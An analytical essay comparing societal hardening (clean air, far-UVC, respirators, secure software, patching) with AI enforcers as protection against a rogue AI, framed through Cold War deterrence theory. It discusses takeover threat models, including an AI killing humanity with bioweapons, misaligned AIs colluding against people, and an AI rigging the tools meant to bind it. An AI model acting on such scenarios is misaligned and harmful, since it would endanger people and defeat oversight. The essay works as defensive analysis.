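# Hardened Defenses or AI Enforcers: Two Ways to Protect People from Rogue AI

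## Two ways to protect people from a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends against human interests and outside human control. Much of the work on this danger aims to keep such systems from arising. A smaller body of work is about how to protect people if one arises anyway, and it covers roughly two approaches. Society can make itself harder to hurt, with cleaner indoor air, software that has fewer flaws and power grids that keep running after a break-in. Or it can rely on other AIs to detect the rogue one, stop it and punish it.

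The two approaches clashed in July 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters had published that April. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories, comes to see people as an obstacle, and in mid-2030 kills nearly all of them with a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the forecasters had let one side's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stayed about where they are today. If the strongest AI can turn fields into solar farms by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then. He preferred defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every rogue AI seems to require one dominant power that watches everybody,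 and a world of rival states doesn't have one. Worse, a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defense system and turn it into a weapon.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed with a good deal of the essay but not with this point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He too would rather harden people's defenses, but often that isn't feasible. People deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they can't give everyone body armor. He wanted to take such things "case by case", and he thought that with AI far beyond human ability, hardening defenses matters less than making sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are on the right side. He thought it may be tolerable if some weaker ones are not.

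Buterin's preference is part of a wider programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack. It goes back to his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained it with a cartoon of a traveler who has a bear behind him and a choice of two roads ahead, one to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. The traveler will die if he stands still or if he runs without looking. Buterin also described two fears that people usually hold separately: that AI kills everyone, and that an organisation given total power to prevent this becomes a Big Brother nobody can ever escape. The second fear helps explain the appeal of hardened defenses, since an air filter gives its owner no power over the neighbors, while a police force of AIs gives great power to whoever controls it.

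Here, hardening means changing targets in advance so that an attack on them fails or does less damage, whoever the attacker is. For example, a well-patched server resists a rogue AI, a criminal gang and a teenage hacker alike. A violation is an act by an AI that harms people or breaks a rule or agreement that protects them. An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects violations by other AIs and stops or punishes the violator. Unlike hardening, an enforcer has to identify the attacker, reach it and overpower it.

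### Denial and punishment

Cold War strategists faced a similar choice. NATO's ground troops in Europe were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so the alliance could either try to field enough force to stop an invasion or threaten to respond to one with nuclear weapons. In a 1959 Princeton monograph, the political scientist Glenn Snyder named these options deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, denial rests on the ability to keep the enemy from taking territory, and punishment rests on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Petersen (2016), in *The Perils of Conventional Deterrence by Punishment*, more plainly describes punishment as inflicting more pain than the attack was worth and denial as making the target "indigestible".

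Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces its capability to do damage. A wall can do both, since it discourages some attackers and obstructs the rest. A threat of punishment can only deter, and carrying it out doesn't protect anyone from the attack that has already happened. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, count denial's ability to protect people when deterrence fails among its advantages. They add that denial doesn't depend on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), and that a state can demonstrate its defenses in exercises more easily than it can prove its will to retaliate.

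The two also differ in how believable they are. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's monograph, writes that punishment threatens great damage with a generally low probability, while denial threatens less damage with a high probability. Punishment is less likely because the punisher fears what would happen next. Petersen asks whether the United States would really bomb Shanghai because China had seized the Senkakus, a group of unoccupied islands. A machine that retaliated automatically would not be held back by this fear, although its builders might well be reluctant to switch it on.

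### When a violation pays

A simple rule puts both routes on one scale. A violation pays when

p × G > q × S

where p is the chance that the violation succeeds, G the gain from success, q the chance of being punished and S the size of the penalty. The left side is what the violator expects to win and the right side what it expects to lose. Suppose an AI values control of a data center at 100, gives itself an even chance of seizing it, and expects a one-in-five chance of a penalty worth 200. It stands to win 50 and lose 40, so it attacks. If better security cuts its chance of success to 0.3, the left side falls to 30 and the attack no longer pays. If an enforcer instead raises the chance of punishment to 0.3, the right side rises to 60, with the same result. Hardening lowers p. Enforcers, so far as they punish, raise q × S.

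The economist Keisuke Nakao (2019) uses a slightly fuller version in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*. His attacker holds back if the benefit of winning times the probability of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less than the payoff from the status quo. The last term matters for AI because a system that already benefits from the existing order has something to lose from a failed attack, even if nobody tries to punish it. In the short rule, that loss belongs in S. Buterin similarly argues that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He reckons his measures against disease could cut the spread of airborne infections ten- to twentyfold, but he doesn't claim they would save everyone in an all-out biological war.

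An older formula shows where the short rule is too kind to punishment. Yamashita takes it from the political scientist Alexander George. Writing r for the probability of retaliation, deterrence is likely to hold when

r(C + R) > (1 − r)B

where C is the attacker's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B its benefit. Here the attacker collects the benefit only if no retaliation comes. For burglary that is odd, because a burglar can enjoy the silver for a year and still go to prison. For a takeover it's about right: an AI that succeeds has also got rid of whoever would have punished it. The penalty can then fall only on failed attempts, and q can't be larger than 1 − p. An AI with a nine-in-ten chance of success runs at most a one-in-ten risk of punishment, and the penalty would have to be more than nine times as large as the prize to hold it back.

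Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes all of these quantities to be. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes the expected punishment in terms of how bad the target thinks it would be and how likely the target thinks it is, and the threatener can be wrong about either. Theodore Roosevelt once announced that he would have to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. Nobody knows yet which threats would fail in this way against an AI. Even deletion may not seem like much of a loss to an AI that has copies elsewhere, or to one that cares about some outcome but not about being around to see it.

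Denial requires less knowledge of this kind. Jervis points out that a defender threatening plain force needs to understand only how the opponent rates its chances of winning, not what it values. Misjudging this also does the defender less harm, because an overconfident AI that attacks a well-hardened target still fails.

### Guards, alarms and late vaccines

Hardening does not always work by denial, nor enforcement by punishment. Snyder conceded that no "absolutely sharp distinction" exists between denial and punishment, and a few ordinary cases show the exceptions.

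A guard who tackles a burglar on the stairs is an agent and not a fixture, but this is still denial because the burglar leaves with nothing. Stopping a violation while it is under way is called interdiction. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) gives an account of denial that fits interdiction, in which the costs that deter fall on the attacker during the attack and where it takes place, "not in counter-attack but in defense". Zilincik and Sweijs put missile defense in the same class, as an active defense that destroys an attack at the point of contact. So an AI enforcer that cuts off a rogue AI's servers halfway through an intrusion lowers p, just as a better lock would. Unlike a lock, though, a guard has to notice the burglar, arrive in time and win the fight.

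Some wolf-hunting also counts as denial. Zilincik and Sweijs classify denial by when it happens, and the earliest kind destroys the enemy's means of attack before an attack begins. Their examples include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that Israel and the United States designed to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities. An enforcer that found and erased a rogue AI's hidden copies before they did anything would also fit this category. Buterin's sheep and wolves therefore don't match Snyder's denial and punishment. Buterin's image sorts protections by whether they act on the target or the attacker, while Snyder sorted them by what deters the attacker.

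An alarm is the reverse of the guard. It is installed like other hardening, but it stops nobody by itself. It brings the police, which raises the chance of punishment and, if they are quick, lowers the chance of success. Similarly, a tamper-proof log of every command on a server won't keep an intruder out, but it may help an enforcer work out whom to go after.

A vaccine that arrives after an outbreak has begun still counts as hardening, because it changes the targets and works without identifying a culprit. It doesn't help people who are already infected. Zilincik and Sweijs include this as a kind of denial that comes after the damage and reduces what the attacker gains from it. In computing and in space, this is usually called resilience. In the rule, it lowers G, or p if success means killing nearly everyone. It can deter only an attacker who expects it, which is a reason to build the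 vaccine factory beforehand and let attackers see it.

### Agreements that an AI could break

The value of an agreement between people and AIs depends on the same arithmetic. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, Lukas Finnveden suggested that several superintelligences, all misaligned, would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the resources. Another commenter, GideonF, was less sure, because one of those AIs might gain more by siding with humanity against the others, in exchange for, say, 80 percent of all the resources within reach, than by sharing them with the other AIs.

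Thane Ruthenis answered that any such deal would be fake. He argued that unaugmented humans could neither enforce it nor check that it was genuine, and that the AI would turn on them as soon as they stopped being useful. He thought asking the AI for tools to bind it wouldn't help, because it would rig them. Finnveden thought the matter was less clear-cut, though he doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share.

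Ruthenis is describing an AI for which p has come close to 1 and q close to 0. A promise doesn't constrain such an AI unless it keeps promises for their own sake. A generous agreement can still help by making peace more attractive, so that the AI loses more if it attempts a betrayal and fails. But circumstances change, and the AI may eventually find that it would benefit from breaking the agreement. People then need protection that doesn't depend on the agreement, either because the betrayal is likely to fail or because a penalty is likely to follow. Hardening has the advantage that people can do it without the AI's consent and without knowing whether it is sincere.

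### When the protector is weaker than the attacker

A protector is outmatched when it has less relevant capability than the attacker. Both sides in the July exchange think people would be unsafe if their protectors fell far enough behind. Buterin calls defense unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody even somewhat keeps up. His defenses also assume that the leading AI doesn't already control the local authorities in charge of physical security, can't hack every country's defenses at once, and doesn't dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. Kokotajlo guessed that a six-month lead would already be too much, since the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure on a large scale takes many years, even for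 an AI bent on takeover.

A result in formal deterrence theory seems to count against hardened defenses. Nakao models a defender who divides a fixed budget between denial and punishment. Denial is a contest in which the stronger side gets a disproportionate advantage. With defending strength d and attacking strength a, the defender prevails with probability dᵏ / (dᵏ + aᵏ), where k is greater than 1. In Nakao's worked case, k is 3 and the attacker's strength is 2. A defender of equal strength then prevails half the time, one with half the attacker's strength one time in nine, and one with a quarter of it one time in 65. Punishment doesn't lose effectiveness this sharply, because each unit adds the same harm to the attacker. In this case, a defender with a budget below about 1.5 deters best by spending it all on punishment. Between 1.5 and about 2.9 it should spend everything on denial, and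 only above that is it worth having both. Nakao's examples of the weakest group are North Korea and terrorist organisations.

This result rests on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. If it did apply, an outmatched humanity should rely on threats rather than defenses such as air filters. First, the model treats denial as one army fighting another, but an air filter, or a program with a mathematical proof of its security, may not give way to a stronger attacker as a smaller army does. Second, the model assumes that even very weak parties can hurt the strong, since a strong state has civilians it cannot fully protect. A rogue AI may have nothing so exposed, and an enforcer would have to find it first. Which approach still protects people when the protector is outmatched depends largely on how far each assumption fails.

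## Hardening against engineered disease

An air filter catches particles by their size, so a virus designed by a superintelligent AI would get through no more easily than an ordinary cold virus. The HEPA filters that hospitals use stop 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 microns across, and as Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, they stop smaller and larger particles even better.

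Disease is a promising case for hardening. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defense against biological weapons, relies on measures that should work against any germ, because a creative attacker has too many options for anyone to prepare for each. These measures are protective equipment, buildings with physical barriers and layers of sterilization, early warning, and medical countermeasures that scientists can develop quickly.

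### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If R stays below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. So a defense can end an epidemic without blocking every infection.

Buterin gets his ten- to twentyfold cut in transmission by combining three measures. Cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can stay away from others, cut it by another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune defenses of the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. An R of 15, which is in the usual range for measles, falls to 0.83, so the disease dies out, but a disease with an R above 18 still spreads.

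He offers these as rough figures that better technology could improve on, and cites no measurements for them. There is a fair amount of evidence for the first.

### Clean air

People can clean the air in a room by letting in outdoor air, filtering the indoor air, or killing the germs in it, usually with ultraviolet light. Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides five if it reduces live virus as much as five roomfuls of clean air every hour would. The number of changes matters as much as the quality of the filter. In a laboratory test that Lerner and colleagues cite, one air change through a HEPA filter cleared 85 percent of coronavirus particles, and seven cleared 99.97 percent.

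The largest field study of ventilation supports Buterin's factor of 4. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared 316 Italian classrooms that had mechanical ventilation with more than 10,000 that relied on windows and drafts. Students in the ventilated rooms had a 74 percent lower risk of infection, about a fourfold reduction, and an 80 percent lower risk, a fivefold reduction, where the system supplied more than 10 liters of air per second for each student. But the ventilated schools had applied for the money to install the equipment, and they may have been more careful in other ways. The ventilated rooms had only 31 recorded cases, and in one of the four provinces the risk was only 29 percent lower.

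Filters did much worse in a randomized trial. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of portable HEPA filters in the bedrooms and common rooms of about half of 91 English care homes. Residents of the homes with filters had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 in the other homes. The adjusted rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the uncertainty range runs from a 36 percent reduction to a 33 percent increase.

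In CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, the air-quality scientists Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr objected that the filters were too small. Each calculated that the filters had changed the air only once or twice an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five changes. They also suspected that staff had often left the filters off. The trial's records make this less likely, since the typical filter was in use on 97 percent of days, although they don't show for how many hours. Weak airflow is the more convincing explanation. But the researchers had chosen low settings because stronger ones are noisy and chill the room, and they doubted residents would have accepted more powerful machines.

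Ultraviolet light has also had striking results in controlled conditions and modest ones in care homes. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them across the upper part of a room, where air currents carry germs through the light. *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* describes a test in which researchers piped air from a ward in Lima to enclosures of guinea pigs for 535 days. About 35 percent of the animals caught tuberculosis when they breathed untreated air, compared with 9.5 percent when the lamps were on.

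Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, then tested ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. Infections fell by about 9 percent, which could be chance. A later analysis of the weekly trend found a 12.2 percent reduction, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The contrast with Lima isn't so surprising, because those guinea pigs could catch tuberculosis only from the ward's air, while a care home resident can also catch a virus from a nurse's hands, from someone coughing across the table, or in a bedroom without a lamp.

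Newer lamps that emit far-UVC light might do better. This light has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, but it still reaches the inside of much smaller germs, so it can shine on a whole room while people are in it. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested it in a Columbia University room where workers clean mouse cages, because the used bedding releases a mouse virus into the air that is harmless to people. Four ceiling lamps cut the live virus in the air samples by 99.8 percent.

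Nobody has yet shown that far-UVC prevents close to that share of infections. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) found 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections in a Danish care home with lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without lamps. In another home, which also had lamps in the bedrooms, the reduction was only 31 percent and may have been zero, although more light should protect residents at least as well. The researchers tested each lamp arrangement in only one home, did not assign homes at random, and included urinary infections in the count. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. The results justify a proper trial but are weak evidence that the lamps prevent infections.

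A fourfold cut from cleaner air is possible, but the randomized trials found nothing close to it. Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 studies in *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* and noted that mathematical models tend to predict larger effects than field studies find, because the models are based on ideal conditions.

The use of these technologies against infection is also at an early stage. In October 2026, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, announced letters of intent to test upper-room ultraviolet devices across whole facilities in Winnipeg and British Columbia. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) partly attributes the slow adoption of far-UVC in healthcare to uncertain regulation and a lack of standard safety and performance guidelines. Far-UVC can also produce ozone, so Hosseini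 Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured the air in a conference room with the lamps running. Price may be less of an obstacle than it was. *Contra Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration* prices one lamp at $500, compared with $2,500 for the model in an earlier cost comparison, and estimates that it gives a 30-square-meter room the equivalent of 11.6 air changes an hour.

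### Masks, early warning and vaccines

Respirators could protect people in places without lamps or filters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed stockpiling elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They can be stored for 20 years and let through about 1% of airborne particles. When two people meet wearing masks that also filter exhaled air, exposure falls by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks the price could fall to $5 to $10 per mask, at which point masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

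Real wearers get much less protection than that, because masks leak and people take them off to eat. In their model of the Italian classrooms, Buonanno and colleagues took respirators to reduce risk by 80 percent in practice, or a factor of 5, which is still more than most of the air-cleaning trials achieved. But somebody has to know when to put the masks on.

Early warning is harder for a new germ than for a known one. An ordinary PCR test copies a stretch of genetic code chosen in advance, so it can miss a virus that nobody has seen. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, air or saliva, and software picks out sequences that are unfamiliar or suddenly becoming common. A rare virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so finding it early takes a lot of sequencing. Some health agencies and research groups already sequence sewage,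 but much routine monitoring still tests only for viruses on a list. Lerner and colleagues are therefore more cautious than Buterin, and write that most testing and surveillance can work ahead of an outbreak only against known pathogens.

A warning doesn't lower R by itself, but it gains time. With an R of 3, an alarm that comes two rounds of infection earlier comes when there are one-ninth as many new cases. To reduce R by Buterin's factor of 3, tests must be cheap enough for nearly everyone to use all the time, and isolation must prevent two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise follow. If isolation prevented only half, his total factor would drop from 18 to 12, and the disease with an R of 15 would keep spreading with an R of 1.25.

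DNA screening works at an earlier stage. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, and many of the largest do so voluntarily. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented. Screening also has to cover every supplier, and Lerner and colleagues warn that affordable benchtop machines may soon let people print DNA themselves. Those machines would need the same checks.

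Vaccines have the best-measured effect of all these layers, but new ones take months to arrive. The first Covid vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases in their main trials, and regulators authorized them roughly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Each vaccine also protects against only specific pathogens. In the English care homes, 94 percent of residents had received a flu vaccine and 96 percent a Covid vaccine, yet residents still averaged about one respiratory infection per winter. An attacker could also design a virus to evade existing vaccines. Buterin imagines an automatic pipeline that turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for tuning the immune system against it, with production close to where people live. Until something like that exists, the other layers have to hold back an outbreak for months.

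### Partial coverage

Even a well-equipped country will have unfiltered kitchens and unventilated buses. Buterin doesn't work out what happens then, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose his full eighteenfold protection applies to a share f of transmissions and the rest go on as before. R then becomes

R × ((1 − f) + f/18)

To stop a disease with an R of 3, protections must cover about 71 percent of potential transmissions, so that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. For an R of 15, they must cover about 99 percent. A society could plausibly reach 71 percent by concentrating on crowded places, but reaching 99 percent would require protecting nearly every home and conversation.

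Coverage below the threshold still saves lives. If half of transmissions are protected, an R of 3 falls to about 1.58. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection then produces about 100 new cases instead of 59,000, which gives vaccine makers much more time. Even if no vaccine comes, 63 percent of people are infected instead of 94 percent, according to the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic. Buterin's hope that a partly failed attack would deter an AI doesn't require full coverage either.

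However, a place's share of floor space is a poor guide to its share of transmissions. MRC-IDE, a group of epidemic modelers at Imperial College London, simulated putting far-UVC lamps in a random 10 percent of the total area where people meet. The lamps reduced the final size of an epidemic by about 7 percent for a disease resembling influenza and about 1 percent for one resembling Covid. When a disease spreads easily, someone who avoids it in a protected office is likely to catch it somewhere else. Starting with the riskiest places would make sense, and the group added that option to its model.

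An attack can still do harm when R is below 1, because a low R limits how many people the first victims infect but not how many the attacker infects directly. At an R of 0.83, each initial case leads to about six cases, including itself. An attacker that infected a million people at once would therefore cause about six million infections before the disease died out.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

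Multiplying 4 by 3 by 1.5 assumes that each layer removes the same fraction of whatever the others leave, which isn't true of layers that block the same infections. Suppose that 3 out of 15 infections happen between people who share a home, and neither cleaner public buildings nor staying at home prevents those. Clean air alone could still cut the 15 to 3.75, and isolation alone could cut it to 5, as Buterin supposes. But the two together can't get below 3. Dividing by 1.5 for stronger immunity leaves an R of at least 2, so the disease spreads. Home filters and masks would help prevent infections at home, so the objection isn't fatal, but it does mean that the layers should cover different routes of transmission.

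Adoption is a bigger worry. Lerner and colleagues point out that equipment that runs all the time, even before anyone knows of an outbreak, has to meet a higher standard than emergency equipment. It must be more effective, because an engineered germ may be more infectious than a natural one. It must also be cheap and safe enough for daily use, and keep working after people lose interest in maintaining it. The care home trials had many small failures of this kind. One English resident kept switching off the nearest air purifier because he didn't like it using electricity. Buterin answers that AI able to cover the plains with factories could also install filters. That addresses the cost and labor but not people switching purifiers off, though quieter machines might help with that.

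The calculation also applies only to infections that people pass to one another, mostly through the air. Filters do little against poisoned food or contaminated water. Buterin makes exceptions for mosquito-sized killer drones and for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He thinks neither could give an AI the sudden, clean victory of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he doesn't explain how.

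Pushing R below 1 doesn't seem to be enough against mirror life, because people could catch it from their surroundings and not only from each other. The immune system recognizes many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror-image bacterium might fit its receptors as badly as a left hand fits a right glove. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10 percent if anyone released such an organism. It could spread throughout the environment, and people would then live as if they had no immune system.

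Snyder-Beattie's team proposes relying on physical defenses, such as respirators and protected buildings, while researchers develop medical ones. Filters and ultraviolet light should work on mirror bacteria, because neither depends on which way round the bacteria's molecules are. But people might have to live behind these defenses for years, and crops and livestock would mostly remain outside. Many biologists who have studied the danger propose that nobody create mirror bacteria. Laboratories may well respect such a ban, but a rogue AI might not, and then somebody would have to find its laboratory and stop the work.

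## Hardening computers and physical infrastructure

Protecting software looks harder than protecting people from disease, because a clever attacker may well find a flaw in a program that everyone else has missed, while cleverness doesn't help against an air filter. But the attacker still needs a mistake to exploit, whether in the code, the settings or the way somebody handles a password. Defenders can remove many of these mistakes in advance and limit what an attacker gains from the rest.

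### Making software harder to attack

The usual way to harden software is to find flaws and patch them. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. AI has made finding flaws much easier. On CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

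Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust and Java, automatically prevent most memory errors. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and a mistake can let one part of a program read or overwrite data that belongs to another. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced roughly 70 percent of the serious flaws in their products to memory errors. Google reported in 2024 that these errors had fallen from 76 percent of the flaws in its Android system to 24 percent in five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. Memory-safe languages don't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as a programmer giving the wrong person access.

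Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that code meets its specification, a precise description of what the code should do. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a proof covers every possible case. Australian researchers completed one in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, which helps explain why such proofs are rare. A proof also depends on its assumptions. If the specification leaves out a rule, the code can break that rule and still be proven correct. And if the processor doesn't behave as its manual describes, correct software can still leak secrets, as researchers found in 2018 with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Buterin accepts this point and wants manufacturers to design critical chips from the start so that others can check them.

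Isolation limits the damage from flaws that remain. A phone, for example, runs each app in a sandbox that keeps it from reaching other apps' data. Isolation combines well with verification, because people then need to prove correct only the code that enforces the isolation. In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. Its testers started with full control of the camera software but couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

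### Buterin's argument that defense wins in the end

Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. Developers today release flawed code and then hurry to fix it. If everyone has access to AI that finds flaws or proves code correct, developers can run it on every change before release, and an attacker who later runs the same AI finds nothing. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among specialists.

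Buterin expects flaws to survive in two kinds of programs: those where it is hard to work out what people want the program to do, and unimportant ones, where companies will prefer new features to better security. He argues that neither exception covers whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". That seems right for the code of a ventilator or a power plant, but only if isolation keeps attackers from reaching it through the unimportant programs. Fixing code also doesn't protect against leaked passwords. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four companies reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

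Buterin's evidence is fairly thin. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, using figures he had an AI research tool compile. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs couldn't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. But those AIs might be the attackers, and security depends on whether the defenders' AIs can write such code.

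The argument therefore depends on who has the best bug-finder. Buterin concedes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent one, the attacker will find many flaws, at least in the short term. A smaller lead could also be enough to find a flaw the defender missed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developer's AI finds 99 percent of them, leaving ten. If the attacker's AI has a 20 percent chance of finding each of those ten, it has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. With one flaw left, its chance is 20 percent, and with none left it is zero, however capable the attacker is. A defender with the weaker AI should therefore focus on making a few small, critical programs flawless, which will help much more than finding most of the bugs in a huge program.

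The argument also depends on how fast people install patches, which Buterin hardly discusses. His account fits new code, but hospitals and waterworks run old code, and whenever someone finds a flaw in it, the owner has to patch the flaw before attackers exploit it. Suppose a company's suppliers release fixes for 200 flaws a month, spread evenly, and the company installs them once a month. Each fix waits about two weeks on average, so the company has an average of about 100 flaws that it could already have fixed. If it installed each fix within a day, it would have at most about seven.

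### The patching programs of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in critical software. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

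In early November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which 217, or about 0.6 percent, had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. Some findings were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

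This count makes the project as a whole look less successful than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Many of the findings were also only candidates. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic described this human review as the bottleneck.

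Newer figures look better. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic had by late November identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12 percent. It had also fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, though many of those may have been minor. The contrast makes sense because a rich company can order its staff to fix its own code, while a volunteer who gets 30 reports from a stranger's AI has to deal with them in their spare time.

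Big suppliers are also keeping up better than volunteers. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched over a thousand in a month. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies open-source projects, small firms and local utilities as the greater concern and recommends that Congress fund help for them. It also notes that the best results for AI-run defenses still come from pilots and controlled settings. AI adds flaws as well as removing them. Some experts estimate that more than 10 percent of the code it writes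 introduces a new vulnerability.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. In September he quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if their AI accidentally crashes a server, but a hospital can't let its own AI take that risk, so somebody has to test the change, approve it and choose a time when the machine can be off. Chismon's view is compatible with Buterin's, which is about the end state. But Buterin doesn't estimate how long the dangerous period before that will last, and a rogue AI could choose to attack during it.

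### How well good practice holds up

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly paired cheap AI models with software that security professionals had built for testing networks. The agency thought that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. The speed, cost and thoroughness of the attacks had changed. An old key that somebody forgot to delete might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI can now find it in minutes. The NCSC also found the attacks easy to detect, though it warned that this may not last. Its sample leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed.

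The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, describes AI-driven campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for all AI.) The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Humans direct these tools, but a rogue AI could use them too.

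Much of the FBI's advice is ordinary hardening, such as putting fewer systems on the internet and replacing permanent machine passwords with ones that soon expire. The FBI also recommends that networks cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically, because a human response would come too late, and that people review the decision afterwards. Cutting them off this way is interdiction, which works only if the network detects the intruder.

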